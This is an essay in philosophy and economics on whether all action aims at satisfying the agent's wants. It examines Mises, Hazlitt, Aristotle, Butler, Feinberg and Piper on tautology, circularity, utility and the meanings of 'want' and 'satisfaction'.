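# Defining the Ultimate End as Satisfaction of Wants: Circularity, Utility and the Good

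## The definition and where it comes from

An ultimate end is something a person pursues for its own sake and not as a means to anything further. Some economists and moral philosophers hold that all action has the same ultimate end, which is to satisfy the wants of the person acting. "Want" here covers any desire, including a desire for a drink or a desire that a stranger's child recover from an illness. Proponents usually grant that their view is true by definition. Critics object that the definition is circular and that no conceivable action could count against it. Defenders answer that nobody has a better account of what people are ultimately after. The dispute spans several fields because economists have used the definition in theories of choice, and moral philosophers have used it in theories of well-being and right conduct.

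### Mises and Hazlitt

The best-known modern statement of the definition comes from the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises in *Human Action* (1949), whose opening chapter is available online as Mises Daily's *Acting Man*. Mises defines action as purposeful behavior and calls the general theory of it "praxeology". On his account, people act only when they feel some uneasiness about how things stand, imagine a state of affairs that would suit them better, and expect that some behavior could remove or at least ease the uneasiness. A perfectly content person would have no reason to act. Mises says the ultimate end of action is "always the satisfaction of some desires of the ...".

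Mises doesn't restrict the content of those desires. Some people care only about improving their own condition, and others feel their neighbors' troubles as keenly as their own. Some want food and fine homes, while others starve themselves for a creed or die for a cause. The definition covers all of them, as well as the neurotic whose behavior looks senseless to an untrained observer and the man who sits idle when he could have stepped in. Mises says that all of these people seek happiness, but only because he uses the word in "a purely formal sense", as a label for whatever a person is aiming at. He therefore calls the proposition that man's unique aim is to attain happiness tautological. It carries no information about where anyone expects to find happiness. Mises accordingly calls praxeology a science of means and not of ends. An economist can advise people on whether their means will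 work, but has no standing to correct what they want.

The idea is much older than Mises. In *Eudaemonism and the Theory of Value*, part of his *Epistemological Problems of Economics*, he traced it to Epicurus, who thought the goal of action was *ataraxia*, or freedom from disturbance. Mises also quoted the German philosopher Friedrich Heinrich Jacobi, who held that we call a thing good because we desire it, rather than desiring it because it is good. Spinoza had said much the same a century earlier. The economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, defending himself against the charge of hedonism, said that by a person's "well-being" he meant "everything that seems to him worth aiming at". In an interview with *The Austrian*, the philosopher David Gordon said he thought Mises got "felt uneasiness" from John Locke.

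Gordon does not accept that Mises's doctrine is purely formal. In *Ludwig von Mises's Epicurean Ethics*, a chapter of the Mises Institute's *The Influence and Significance of Human Action After 75 Years* (2026), he calls Mises a psychological hedonist, someone who thinks that pleasure and pain motivate everybody, at least over a long period. If Gordon is right, Mises was making a claim about human minds that could be false. Gordon's reading has some support, since an uneasiness that a person feels is a mental state and not just a label. But Mises explicitly calls pleasure and pain formal notions. He had reason to treat them this way, since he argued in *Utilitarianism and Rationalism and the Theory of Action* that none of the ancient objections to hedonism applies once a theorist empties the two words of content. But nobody can then use the doctrine to predict what a given person will do.

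Henry Hazlitt, an American economic journalist who admired Mises, writes in *The Foundations of Morality* (1964) that everyone desires his own long-run happiness, and that this is true "if only because it is tautological". By "long-run happiness" he means whatever we actually desire in the long run. Mises had used the same tautology to keep economists from judging ends, but Hazlitt made it the starting point of ethics and drew conclusions from it about what people ought to do.

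Hazlitt is not quite consistent about what kind of statement he has made. Two chapters earlier he calls it a fact that every man "in his cool and rational moments" seeks his own long-run happiness. His definition makes it trivially true that whatever a person wants in the long run is that person's long-run happiness, but it does not follow from the definition that everybody has settled long-run wants, or gives them priority when calm. Hazlitt needs the qualification about cool moments because he admits that people in a rage or in the grip of a craving often go for the momentary satisfaction. In the preface to the second edition, in 1972, he says that if he were writing afresh he would use "happiness" less often and "satisfaction", "well-being" or "good" more often, and would spend less effort on specifying the ultimate goal.

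### Chains of ends

Hazlitt illustrates means and ends with a man looking for a job. Asked why he wants the job, the man says he needs the money. Asked why he needs the money, he says he wants a comfortable home where he can raise children. The job and the money are means, but he also aims at each along the way, so philosophers call them intermediate ends. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, in *The Good of Man*, offers a test for the ultimate end: it is the last answer the agent can give when asked why he is doing something. The question asks for the man's reasons. His upbringing or his hormones might explain his behavior, but they would not be an answer in von Wright's sense.

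One thing can be a means and an end at once. Hazlitt imagines a couple who travel by boat from New York to the Greek islands, and the wife finds the crossing the best part of the trip. Misers are the unhappy case, since they keep piling up money long after they have stopped wanting it for anything.

The classic argument that such a chain has a last member is in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, Book I. If we chose everything for the sake of something else, Aristotle says, the process would go on to infinity and our desire would be "empty and vain". He seems to assume that a means gets its point from what it leads to, so if nothing in the chain had a point of its own, the whole chain would be pointless.

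That is plausible, but Peter Vranas observes in *Aristotle on the Best Good* (2005) that a chain can lack a last member without being infinite, because it can run in a circle. Suppose someone eats to have the strength to work, works to earn money, and earns money to eat. The classicists Sarah Broadie and Christopher Rowe have replied that a person in such a circle could get everything he desires and still gain nothing he really wants, since he wants none of it for itself. Vranas answers that he may also want some of it for itself. If the worker simply likes eating, his desires are not empty, even though he pursues nothing in the circle only for its own sake.

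Suppose, though, that every chain does have a last member. It does not follow that they all have the same one. Every flight lands at some airport, and there is no airport at which every flight lands. In logical notation, with $x$ ranging over actions and $y$ over ends, the step from

$$\forall x\,\exists y\,(x \text{ aims ultimately at } y) \quad\text{to}\quad \exists y\,\forall x\,(x \text{ aims ultimately at } y)$$

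is invalid. J. L. Ackrill, Elizabeth Anscombe and Peter Geach all accused Aristotle of taking it. Vranas thinks that he can acquit him. He reads Aristotle as starting from two separate assumptions: that there is some end for the sake of which we pursue every end, and that there is some end which we pursue for the sake of no other. Call the end in the first assumption $a$. We pursue every end other than $a$ for the sake of $a$, so none of those can be the end in the second assumption. Only $a$ is left, and it is therefore the one ultimate end. The proof is sound as far as it goes, but a doubter will ask for grounds for the first assumption. Aristotle's own support for it is that some pursuits serve others, as bridle-making serves riding and riding serves generalship, and that politics directs them all.

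Many philosophers have denied that there is any such ultimate end. Thomas Hobbes wrote that there is no utmost aim and that felicity is a continual progress of desire from one object to the next. *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics*, which quotes him, adds that everyone has a number of independent desires, none of which depends on another as wanting a means depends on wanting an end. Von Wright calls it "sheer nonsense" to suppose that every series of why-questions must finish with a reference to happiness. He describes a king who gives all his energy to making his subjects happy. Even if the king's own happiness consists in doing so, von Wright says, it would distort the facts to claim that he does it in order to become happy himself.

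Hazlitt, by contrast, argued that ends cannot be irreducibly plural, because we choose between them all the time, so one of any two must be nearer to being ultimate for us. This does not seem to follow. If a man would rather go to the symphony tonight than play bridge, he ranks one above the other, but that doesn't show that he wants both for the sake of some third thing. Later in the same chapter, Hazlitt accepted, "in the interests of psychological realism", the philosopher Charles Stevenson's point that people habitually have many ends in view.

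The definition is attractive here because it applies to both cases. The job-hunter's chain stops at his children and the concertgoer's stops at the music, but each was also trying to satisfy a want. They could both fit the same description without sharing a goal.

### Formal and substantive ends

A formal end names only the role of an ultimate aim, much as "the winner of the race" names a role. A spectator can use that phrase correctly before the race without knowing who will win. A substantive end specifies what fills the role, such as pleasure or knowledge.

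Aristotle distinguishes naming the highest good from saying what it consists in. Nearly everyone calls it happiness (*eudaimonia*), he says, but they agree only on the word. They disagree about what happiness is, and the same man will say health when he is ill and wealth when he is poor. Aristotle then argues that the highest good must be final, meaning that we always choose it for itself and never for the sake of something else, and self-sufficient, meaning that it alone makes life desirable and lacking in nothing. Happiness meets both conditions, but he remarks that calling it the chief good "seems a platitude" and that we still want a clearer account of what it is.

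Aristotle bases his account on function. A flute-player or a sculptor has a characteristic activity, and does well by performing it well. If human beings have such an activity too, it cannot be nutrition and growth, which plants share, or perception, which horses and oxen share. That leaves the activity of reason. The human good is therefore rational activity performed with excellence, or in the usual translation "activity of soul in accordance with virtue", over a complete life. One can doubt nearly every step, including whether human beings have a function at all. But the conclusion has content. It implies, for example, that a man who wants only sensual enjoyment, and gets it, does not have the good life.

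So Aristotle's ultimate end is not simply whatever a person wants. The Broadview Press edition of the *Nicomachean Ethics* (2024) translates the Greek *telos* as "goal" where Aristotle means a good that someone consciously pursues, and as "end" where he means the completion of a thing's nature. People can have goals that do nothing to complete their nature. Mises's account has no place for this distinction. He stops at the platitude on principle, because he holds that nobody is qualified to declare what would make another person happier.

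### Tautologies and kinds of definition

A tautology is a statement that is true because of what its words mean, whatever the facts are. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) uses the invented word "raimex" to mean a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Given that definition, we can be certain that "raimexes are rational" without observing any.

A circular definition includes the term it is supposed to define, or a close relative of that term, according to the glossary from Broadview Press. Philosophers often also call a pair of definitions circular if each explains its own term only by means of the other's. The definition of "raimex" produces a tautology but is not circular, because people can learn what "rational" means without having heard of raimexes. So when Mises and Hazlitt grant that their statement is tautological, they are not conceding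 that it is circular.

What a tautology can establish depends on the kind of definition behind it. The raimex definition is stipulative. It gives a word a meaning regardless of what anyone meant by it before, so it cannot be mistaken, but for the same reason it cannot establish anything new. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a mere stipulation should not enable us to find out things about the moon, and presumably the same goes for human motives. A descriptive definition reports what a word already means, so it can be wrong, and a poor fit with existing usage is an objection to it. Explication, as the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called it, falls between the two. It keeps the central uses of a word and revises the rest for some purpose.

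Mises is most naturally read as stipulating a definition. He says that there is "no valid objection" to a usage on which all action is a striving for happiness, which is how people talk when they propose a usage. He could also be read as explicating the word, giving it a meaning that is useful to economists. Hazlitt is harder to place. He stipulates when he calls happiness another name for what we desire in the long run, but he also offers "health, happiness, and well-being" as the nearest English for Aristotle's *eudaimonia*, and those words already have settled meanings for readers. If he is reporting usage, his definition is open to question, because many ordinary speakers would not say that the ultimate end of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade was the satisfaction of his own desire.

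Mises's followers dislike hearing economics as a whole called a "mere tautology." Hans-Hermann Hoppe, in *My Discovery of Human Action and of Mises as a Philosopher* (2024), recalls that for the logical positivists a supposedly certain truth about reality could only be a convention about words or a hypothesis still to be tested. He found that Mises defended a third possibility, the synthetic a priori, which is a statement about the world that we can know without experiment. The argument over whether praxeology rests on any such statement continues, for instance in Walter Block's *The synthetic a priori. Rejoinder to Linsbichler* (2025). But even if "human beings act" is synthetic a priori, that does not make the sentence about happiness synthetic a priori too, and Mises himself called that sentence tautological.

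Writers on the subject have leaned on the definition for at least four further claims:

- People always act from a concern for their own satisfaction, so that generosity is self-interest in disguise. Mises and Hazlitt both reject this, and in 1972 Hazlitt offered to withdraw any sentence of his that seemed to imply it, but readers slide into it easily.
- All action is rational. Mises says so directly, and regards the phrase "rational action" as a redundancy.
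- What is good for people is getting what they want. Hazlitt uses "happiness" and "well-being" as synonyms and so passes from one to the other without argument. An article in Mises Daily is more careful: a man's liking for vanilla ice cream explains why he goes after it, and leaves open whether he is right to like it.
- The right moral rules are those that best help everyone to satisfy their wants, which for Hazlitt means the rules that promote social cooperation.

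## Three things that "satisfying a want" can mean

In *Human Society in Ethics and Politics* (1955), Bertrand Russell gives his wish that somebody would discover a proof of Fermat's last theorem as an example of a desire that has no connection with himself, except that he feels it. He adds that one may be glad to see a brilliant young mathematician get a grant to look for the proof, and that this gladness is satisfaction but hardly self-interest. Hazlitt quotes the passage in support of his own view. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, after Russell's death in 1970.

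If "satisfied" means fulfilled, Wiles's proof satisfied Russell's want, because the state of affairs Russell wanted came about. Chris Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014) equates the fulfilment of a desire with getting what we want, and holds that things go worse for us when we want something to be the case and it never is. Neither condition requires the person to know or feel anything. It is doubtful, though, that the proof did Russell any good.

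If "satisfied" refers to felt satisfaction, Russell's want was not satisfied, because he was not there to feel anything. He could also have felt satisfied while his want remained unfulfilled, for example if a colleague had told him in 1960 that someone had found a proof, and the fatal error in it came to light only after his death.

A person can also be said to satisfy a want whenever he gets the option he is disposed to choose. Suppose that in 1955 Russell had sat on a committee and voted for the young mathematician's grant rather than for a new telescope. On this choice reading, he would have satisfied his want as soon as the grant was approved, before anyone had proved anything.

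### Where the definition is a tautology

On the fulfilment reading, it is easy to make it true by definition that all action aims at satisfying the agent's wants. A want that $p$ is fulfilled exactly when $p$ is the case, so to aim at fulfilling a want for a proof is just to aim at a proof. If we stipulate that a person wants whatever he aims at for its own sake, then every action with an ultimate end aims at fulfilling some want. It doesn't follow that people get what they aim at, since Russell's mathematician might have spent the grant and found nothing.

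On the choice reading, the option a person "most wants" is by definition the one he would choose from those available. It is then trivially true that people choose what they most want. Economists' theory of revealed preference is based on roughly this idea. Hazlitt moves towards it when he says that preferring the symphony to bridge is "perhaps equivalent" to saying that the symphony would give us more pleasure.

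The felt-satisfaction reading, by contrast, makes a claim about psychology. On this reading, Russell would have voted for the grant to have a certain experience. He was in his eighties and might well have expected to die before anyone finished the proof, but the vote would still have made sense for someone who wanted the theorem proved. A defender could reply that Russell would have enjoyed casting the vote or thinking about the future proof. Perhaps he would have, but we would need evidence about Russell to show this, which a definition can't supply.

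Hazlitt does not distinguish these readings. He says that at any moment we do what gives us most satisfaction, or least dissatisfaction. If he means the feeling, this is false, because people often choose things that disappoint them. At most, we do what we *expect* to satisfy us most. If he means only that we do what we choose to do, the claim is trivial. His account of martyrs clearly treats satisfaction as a feeling. He says the martyr accepts torture because he prefers physical agony to the "spiritual anguish" of repudiating his God or betraying his friends. But a man who refuses to betray his friends may be concerned about them rather than about his own anguish. Suppose his captors offered him a drug that would erase all memory of the betrayal. If he only wanted to avoid anguish, he would have an excellent reason to take it.

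### Butler and Rashdall on what hunger aims at

The Anglican bishop Joseph Butler, in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726), denies that hunger aims at pleasure. People enjoy eating food but would not enjoy swallowing a stone. Butler says this is because we have "an affection or appetite to one thing more than another". The enjoyment therefore depends on a prior appetite, and he concludes that this appetite is for the food itself, not the pleasure of eating it.

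Butler accepted that people also want to be happy. He called this general desire self-love, and contrasted it with particular passions such as hunger, ambition and revenge. We seek external things from self-love only as means to happiness, while the particular passions "rest in the external things themselves". He thought self-love alone couldn't make a person happy, because happiness consists in gratifying the particular passions, and a person must have some before he can gratify them.

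The American philosopher Joel Feinberg (1978) illustrates this in *Psychological Egoism* with a man called Jones, who has no curiosity, is bored by scenery, art, sport and conversation, and is not troubled by other people's misery. His one overwhelming desire is to be happy, and Feinberg thinks he is bound to fail.

The argument about the stone rests on a premise that does not hold for every kind of pleasure. Feinberg distinguishes pleasant sensations, like the feel of a hot bath, from the satisfaction of getting something one wanted. Only the satisfaction presupposes a desire. Sugar can please someone who did not want anything sweet, so part of the difference between food and stones may lie in how they taste.

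The philosopher Elliott Sober (1992) has a more serious objection. He argues that Butler's premises concern what people want, while hedonism concerns why they want it. Suppose a woman has learned that eating is pleasant, and wants food for that reason. She does want food, and might get no satisfaction from her dinner if she didn't, but her ultimate aim is still pleasure. Sober says that even if we could get pleasure only by wanting external things, this wouldn't show why we want them.

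An egoist might also answer Butler by dropping the claim about feelings. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of Butler's argument, I derive welfare from playing hockey only if I want to play hockey for its own sake. The egoist can consistently accept this and add that the satisfaction of that desire is itself part of my welfare. But if "satisfaction" here means only that I get to play, the egoist has switched from felt satisfaction to fulfilment.

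Butler's argument therefore does not refute hedonism, but it weakens the most popular reason for believing it, that people usually feel pleased when they get what they want. Feinberg borrows a comparison from William James. An ocean liner burns coal throughout every crossing, but nobody would infer that it crosses the ocean to burn coal.

Hastings Rashdall made a charge related to Butler's in *The Theory of Good and Evil* (1907). He argues that we imagine a thing will be pleasant because we desire it, and that hedonists reverse this order when they say we desire it because we imagine it will be pleasant. In the passages Hazlitt quotes, Rashdall calls this inversion a "hysteron-proteron" that "puts the cart before the horse". Russell's wish fits his account. News of a proof would have pleased Russell because he wanted one, and news about a theorem he did not care about might not have pleased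 him. Russell said that the desire for food is direct, except in a gourmet, and that the pleasure is often due to the desire.

Both men nevertheless conceded too much. Rashdall said that the gratification of every desire necessarily gives pleasure, and Russell said that we always get a certain pleasure when we achieve our object. Russell's own wish for a proof is a counterexample, if achieving an object just means that the wanted thing happens. Counterexamples are more common among living people. Feinberg observes that fulfilment often brings no feeling of contentment, and sometimes brings "the bitter taste of ashes".

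### Hazlitt's reply

Hazlitt thinks Butler and Rashdall both draw too fine a distinction. He says "I desire the satisfaction of my desires" is an abstract way of saying "When I am hungry, I desire food." If so, Rashdall's complaint amounts to the trivial claim that we desire a pleasure only because we desire it.

If satisfaction is fulfilment, Hazlitt has a point. Wanting food and wanting one's desire for food to be fulfilled are hard to tell apart, since the same event would fulfil both. But he also calls food "merely the specific means of satisfying a specific desire", which does not fit with the rest of his reply, because on this reading getting the food is itself the satisfaction. If getting it is only a means, the satisfaction must be something further, presumably a feeling, and Butler and Rashdall were right to ask whether hungry people really want that feeling. Hazlitt warns elsewhere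 in the chapter that "pleasure" can mean either sensual pleasure or "a valued state of consciousness". Fulfilment is neither of these, since a desire can be fulfilled without the person ever being aware of it, as Russell was never aware of Wiles's proof.

A difficulty remains even if Hazlitt sticks to fulfilment. "He aims at the satisfaction of his desires" can describe two quite different people:

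- Russell aims at a proof, and a proof is something he wants.
- Russell aims at a match between his wants and the facts, whatever his wants happen to be.

A pill might replace someone's wish for a proof of Fermat's theorem with an equally strong wish for a proof of Pythagoras's theorem. Mathematicians have had proofs of Pythagoras's theorem for over two thousand years, so the pill would immediately make his wants match the facts. Someone who cared only about that match should take it, but someone who wanted a proof of Fermat's theorem would see no point in it, because it wouldn't help prove the theorem. "I want food" states the ordinary kind of aim, and Hazlitt's abstract sentence is equivalent to it only if we don't read his sentence as reporting an interest in the match.

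Some people try to limit their wants. In a lecture in the Gifford Archives, von Wright describes an ascetic ideal on which the safest road to happiness is to have as few and as modest wants as possible. He calls the extreme form "crippled". He says a person with no wants would escape the unhappiness of frustration but would not necessarily be happy.

Could a desire for the satisfaction of one's desires be the only desire a person had? It would be like a shopping list whose only entry is "everything on this list". Suppose that Russell wants $p_1, \dots, p_n$ to come about. If he also wants all those wants fulfilled, and we call the object of this additional want $D$, then

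$$D \leftrightarrow (p_1 \land \dots \land p_n).$$

All the content of $D$ comes from Russell's other wants. If we take those away, the general want can only be about itself. We get $D \leftrightarrow D$, which doesn't specify what would have to happen for him to get what he wants.

Feinberg reaches the same result by asking questions. If someone says that all men desire only satisfaction, we can ask what it is the satisfaction of. The answer is their desires. If we then ask what they desire, the answer is satisfaction again, and so on without end. He directs this argument at people who use "satisfaction" to mean a feeling of gratification, but the same regress arises if they mean fulfilment.

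Hazlitt would probably accept much of this. He says that asking a man to imagine pleasure without any of its sources is like asking him to imagine being in love, but not with anybody. He can therefore treat "I desire the satisfaction of my desires" as a summary of many particular desires. That summary is harmless, but it does not describe a further end for which Russell wants the proof. A general want can also be real. Someone who saves for old age may want to be able to get whatever he wants then, without knowing what that will be. But he expects to have other wants, and he isn't pursuing that general aim every time he eats.

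### From "my desire" to "my satisfaction"

Many people find it obvious that everyone is always out for himself. Feinberg traces this partly to an argument he quotes from the philosopher Austin Duncan-Jones, who stated it to reject it. The argument is that all my actions come from my own motives, so I am always trying to satisfy my own desires, and therefore I am always pursuing something for myself, or seeking my own satisfaction. That sounds like a description of a selfish man, and it seems to apply to everyone.

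Feinberg points out that the argument starts from a tautology, that my desires are mine, and concludes that I want only things for myself. That conclusion is a factual claim about people, and a tautology cannot entail a factual claim. The mistake, he says, is to confuse where a motive comes from with what it aims at. The motives of a voluntary action always come from the agent, whether a nurse or a thief, so whether a motive is selfish depends on its object. Anyone who counts an act as selfish merely because the agent's own motive prompted it is in effect demanding that an unselfish act have no motive at all.

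The word "satisfy" makes it easy to confuse a desire of one's own with a desire for something for oneself. Satisfying my desires may mean only bringing about what I want, while "my own satisfaction" suggests a pleasant state I hope to be in. Russell wanted a proof, but not for himself in any sense that would interest an egoist. *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons* (Moran 2025) describes a theory of motivation that depends on the same confusion.

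Butler had already pointed out that if we call every affection self-love because it is a man's own, then no creature can act from anything else. He allowed that people may use words as they please, but we would then need new words to distinguish a man who coolly calculates his own advantage from one who accepts certain ruin for revenge or friendship. Revenge shows that a disinterested motive need not be a kind one, since an avenger may want his enemy dead and not care what becomes of himself.

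Feinberg tests the egoist's argument on a possibly apocryphal story about Abraham Lincoln. Lincoln was telling a fellow passenger on a coach that all men are selfish in doing good when they passed a sow whose piglets were in danger of drowning. He stopped the coach and lifted the piglets out. When the passenger asked how this was selfish, Lincoln said he had done it for his own peace of mind. Feinberg replies that rescuing the piglets could not have given Lincoln any peace of mind unless he already cared about them.

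That seems right as far as it goes, but Sober's point applies here too. Lincoln could have cared about the piglets, felt distress for them, and climbed down from the coach chiefly to relieve it. To settle the question, we would want to find out by experiment whether he would still have rescued them if he could have had peace of mind without doing so.

### Two senses of "want"

The word "want" is also ambiguous. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes wanting something in a behavioral sense from being genuinely attracted to it. To want something behaviorally is to be disposed to try to get it, for whatever reason. In this sense, we want to do whatever we do voluntarily, and the strength of a want depends on which options we would choose over others. To be genuinely attracted to something is to find it appealing, to have some enthusiasm for it, and usually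 to view the prospect with pleasure. People can voluntarily do things that they have no desire to do in this second sense.

Heathwood borrows an example from the philosopher Justin Gosling. A man who has worked indoors all morning longs for a walk in the country. Then a note arrives from a deeply depressed acquaintance who relies on his company, and he reluctantly visits the acquaintance instead. Gosling says the man did not want to make the visit at all. A skeptic will object that he was free to take the walk, so he must have wanted the visit more. Heathwood thinks each is right in one sense of "want". He also cites Derek Parfit's example of a friend who says he doesn't want them to do what he himself wants to do, but what the other friend wants to do. This would be a contradiction if "want" had only one meaning.

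The choice reading has to use the behavioral sense, since it identifies what people want with what they are disposed to choose. It therefore counts some odd dispositions as wants. Heathwood discusses Warren Quinn's example of a man in a strange state that disposes him to turn on a radio whenever he sees that it is off. Quinn doesn't think this state gives the man any reason to turn on radios, but on the choice reading, the man satisfies a want each time he turns one on.

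A person can be genuinely attracted to a prospect without ever feeling satisfied, because the attraction comes beforehand. Russell presumably found the idea of a proof appealing, but he never had the satisfaction of learning that there was one. The felt-satisfaction reading nevertheless draws much of its appeal from genuine attraction. When we picture someone pursuing a thing that excites him, we naturally suppose that he will enjoy getting it, and then easily suppose that the enjoyment is what he is after.

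Whether the definition is a tautology under the fulfilment reading depends on which sense of "want" it uses. In the behavioral sense, Gosling's man wanted to make the visit, or wanted something he hoped the visit would achieve, and the definition holds for him as it does for everyone. In the sense of genuine attraction, he wanted a walk in the country, and the definition is false because he acted voluntarily without aiming to fulfil that want or any other attraction he felt. Mises and Hazlitt's statement can be true of all action only if "want" has the behavioral sense.

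Satisfaction in that sense involves very little of what the word ordinarily suggests. In another of Heathwood's cases, two friends both badly want the last slice of pizza. One of them says that he couldn't eat another thing and tells his friend to take it. He would make the same choice again. In the behavioral sense he got what he most wanted, even though he goes on craving the slice all evening.

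## Whether the definition is circular

Critics who call the definition circular may be making any of four complaints, and an answer to one of them need not answer the others:

- "Want" and "action" get their meaning only from each other.
- The statement that people act to satisfy their wants would be true whatever anybody did.
- It does not explain why anybody did anything.
- Nobody could use it to decide what to do.

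### Robinson's complaint about utility

In *Economic Philosophy* (1962), the Cambridge economist Joan Robinson called utility "a metaphysical concept of impregnable circularity". Economists define utility as the quality in goods that makes people want to buy them, she said, and then treat people's wanting to buy the goods as proof that the goods have utility. She had already expressed doubts about the word in *A Digression on the Buyer*, a chapter of a book she first published in 1933. There she asks why a man gave a penny for a banana, and admits that nobody has a perfectly satisfactory definition of the utility that supposedly made him buy it.

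Applied to the banana, the circle has two steps:

- He bought the banana because it had utility for him.
- We know that it had utility for him because he bought it.

The word "because" introduces a cause in one line and evidence in the other, which is not in itself a mistake. A hiker can say that a fox made the tracks in the snow, and that he knows a fox came by because he saw the tracks. His explanation is acceptable because there are other ways to find out about foxes. Robinson's complaint is justified only if there is no evidence of utility besides purchases, or if "it has utility for him" just means that he buys it.

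Independent evidence about wants would break the circle. Suppose that before the man reached the stall, he had eaten nothing since breakfast and had told a friend he was hungry. We could then predict that he would have walked past the stall after a big lunch, and that he would have taken an apple if the bananas had run out. A painter who needed a banana for a still life would have bought one even after a big lunch, and would have had no use for an apple. Either want would explain the purchase, so we need the other evidence to tell which one he had.

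Whether economists reason in Robinson's circle depends on where they start. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that classical theorists started from preferences, gave them some content, such as a liking for pleasure, and derived choices from them. Revealed preference theorists start from choices and treat a preference ordering as a formal representation of them. Representing choices this way is not circular, but it is circular to then give the ordering as the reason for those same choices.

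A later textbook of Robinson's has a version that is easier to defend. Naked Capitalism's *Joan Robinson's "Introduction to Modern Economics"* (2014) quotes her as writing that individuals buy commodities "to enjoy utility consuming them". We can sometimes detect enjoyment without looking at purchases, for instance by asking the buyer whether he liked his banana. But Robinson also objected to the rhetoric. She used "metaphysical" to mean language that conveys no facts, describes no logical relations and gives no precise instructions, and "yet is calculated to affect conduct". Because utility sounds like a good thing, a reader who learns that every sale yields utility may think he has heard an argument for markets.

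Mises noticed a circle of the same kind and avoided it. In the chapter that Mises Daily reprints, he says that calling action the manifestation of a man's will would add nothing to our knowledge, since "will" only means the faculty of choosing and acting on the choice. He also distinguishes wants from actions. A man who wishes the clouds would go away, but knows he can do nothing about them, has a want that leads to no action. The complaint about meaning therefore fails against Mises.

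The charge of circularity comes closer to succeeding against Murray Rothbard, who trained with Mises. The central idea of Rothbard's *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* (1956) is "demonstrated preference", the principle that a man's actual choice shows what he prefers. The economist Alan Sweezy had objected that "each man acts as he desires" is circular. Rothbard answered that desires and ends are what distinguish human action from the movements of the bodies that physicists study. This reply is fair, because it is a substantive fact that people have desires and planets do not. But it doesn't justify inferring a particular desire from a single choice and then explaining the choice by that desire.

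### Piper's dilemma

A statement can avoid Robinson's circularity and still be true whatever happens. If we stipulate that people want whatever they aim at for its own sake, no action could show that somebody was not aiming to fulfil a want. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, the philosopher Adrian Piper (2013) argues that utility theorists who claim their theory covers all rational action must accept that it is either vacuous in this way or self-contradictory.

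Piper criticizes the principle she calls (U): "If a rational agent acts, she maximizes utility." Philosophers in the tradition of David Hume put no limits on what a rational person may ultimately want. Piper says that without these limits, we can treat any end as a source of utility, so any behavior will count as maximizing utility.

Piper begins with the pursuit of a single goal, where maximizing utility means acting efficiently. In her example, Reginald is a mole in a local bureaucracy, assigned to obstruct its work. He persuades his superiors that more paperwork would be good, then floods his staff with useless forms. He is efficient at making the office inefficient. If a person counts as efficient merely for achieving whatever he set out to achieve, Piper argues, then anyone who acts with deliberate intent is efficient, and the word excludes nothing. If efficiency means something narrower,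 it is one manner of acting among others, like honesty or good taste, and a person may or may not care about it.

A theorist could apply (U) to all of a person's ends together. Myrtle wants to live simply, get things done efficiently and hold down a full-time job, but chopping firewood and weaving her own cloth take up a lot of time. She has to decide how much of each end to give up for the others. Piper calls the resulting arrangement a "coherence set". (U) now seems to have some content, because Myrtle might fail to make her ends fit together.

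Piper's test case is Sylvester, who decides that he would be happier overall as a rich dentist than as a poet. He then finds himself writing poems, publishing a little magazine and neglecting his practice, and he is deeply troubled about it. A utility theorist could say any of three things:

- Sylvester is failing to maximize utility, and so is acting irrationally.
- His behavior shows that he has reordered his priorities, so he is maximizing utility after all.
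- His literary activities are not genuine actions of his.

Piper thinks a utility theorist should conclude that Sylvester is irrational. Attributing new priorities to him makes (U) vacuous, because the theorist could do the same for anyone. Denying that he acts is hard to believe, since publishing a magazine is clearly an action. But Piper does not think Sylvester has to be irrational. Poetry may be more important to him without being more satisfying. If so, some rational actions do not maximize utility, and (U) is not universal.

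Her argument that (U) contradicts itself assumes that it has content and that every rational agent must nevertheless conform to it. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Maximizing utility is itself an end, in the sense that the agent would hold back from an action if she found that it hindered this end.
2. This end ranks above all her others, and she may never sacrifice it for any of them.
3. To rank it above the others, she must judge that it has lower opportunity costs than they do.
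4. That judgment treats it as something she could give up, which the second step rules out.

Piper concludes that the end both has and lacks a place at the top of the agent's ranking. This contradiction disappears if utility is one consideration among several. No one can justify the end by saying that maximizing utility would maximize utility, just as no one can justify satisfying a desire by saying that this would satisfy the desire. Piper accepts that people do sometimes try to maximize utility, and she does not challenge the use of the theory for such things as insurance and financial investments.

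Piper thinks the dilemma remains under each of three interpretations of "utility". On the conscious interpretation, which she calls phenomenological, utility is happiness, pleasure or felt satisfaction, and all of a person's other ends are means to it. On the unconscious or "psychoanalytic" interpretation, self-destructive actions maximize the satisfaction of desires the person is unaware of. She objects that when an action looks self-defeating, "an unconscious desire it satisfies can always be found".

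The behavioral interpretation infers utility from what people do, but people sometimes conceal their preferences. The theorist can then say that a man who acts against his apparent preferences is satisfying a covert one, perhaps a preference for concealment. Piper adopts the economist Amartya Sen's point that behavior can reveal a preference only if there is an inner state for it to reveal. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, later argued that we cannot even determine whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something outside those choices, such as the person's objectives or values. If a man buys a banana on Monday and refuses one on Tuesday, we need to know what he was trying to achieve before we can call his choices inconsistent.

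Piper seems right that unconscious desires and covert preferences make (U) vacuous, at least when nobody can check for them separately. Her treatment of conscious utility is less convincing. If utility is felt satisfaction, then Sylvester is a counterexample to (U), which makes the principle false rather than vacuous or contradictory. A hedonist can claim that everyone in fact pursues pleasure without claiming that this is conceptually necessary, just as a zoologist can claim that all swans are white. A single counterexample could refute either claim. Piper comes close to this view in a footnote, where she says that classical utility theory seems mistaken on common-sense psychological grounds, because pleasure may be only a side effect of what we aim at.

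A defender could also reject the first step, because maximizing utility need not be a further aim on a person's list. In what *Rationality Preferences and Utility Theory* calls ordinal utility theory, economists suppose that people rank their alternatives. To say that a person maximizes utility is to say that she picks the one she ranks highest. Piper expects some critics to object that agents maximize utility whether or not they intend to, and she thinks a follower of Hume would be mistaken to say so. But Myrtle can grow her vegetables intentionally without intending to maximize anything.

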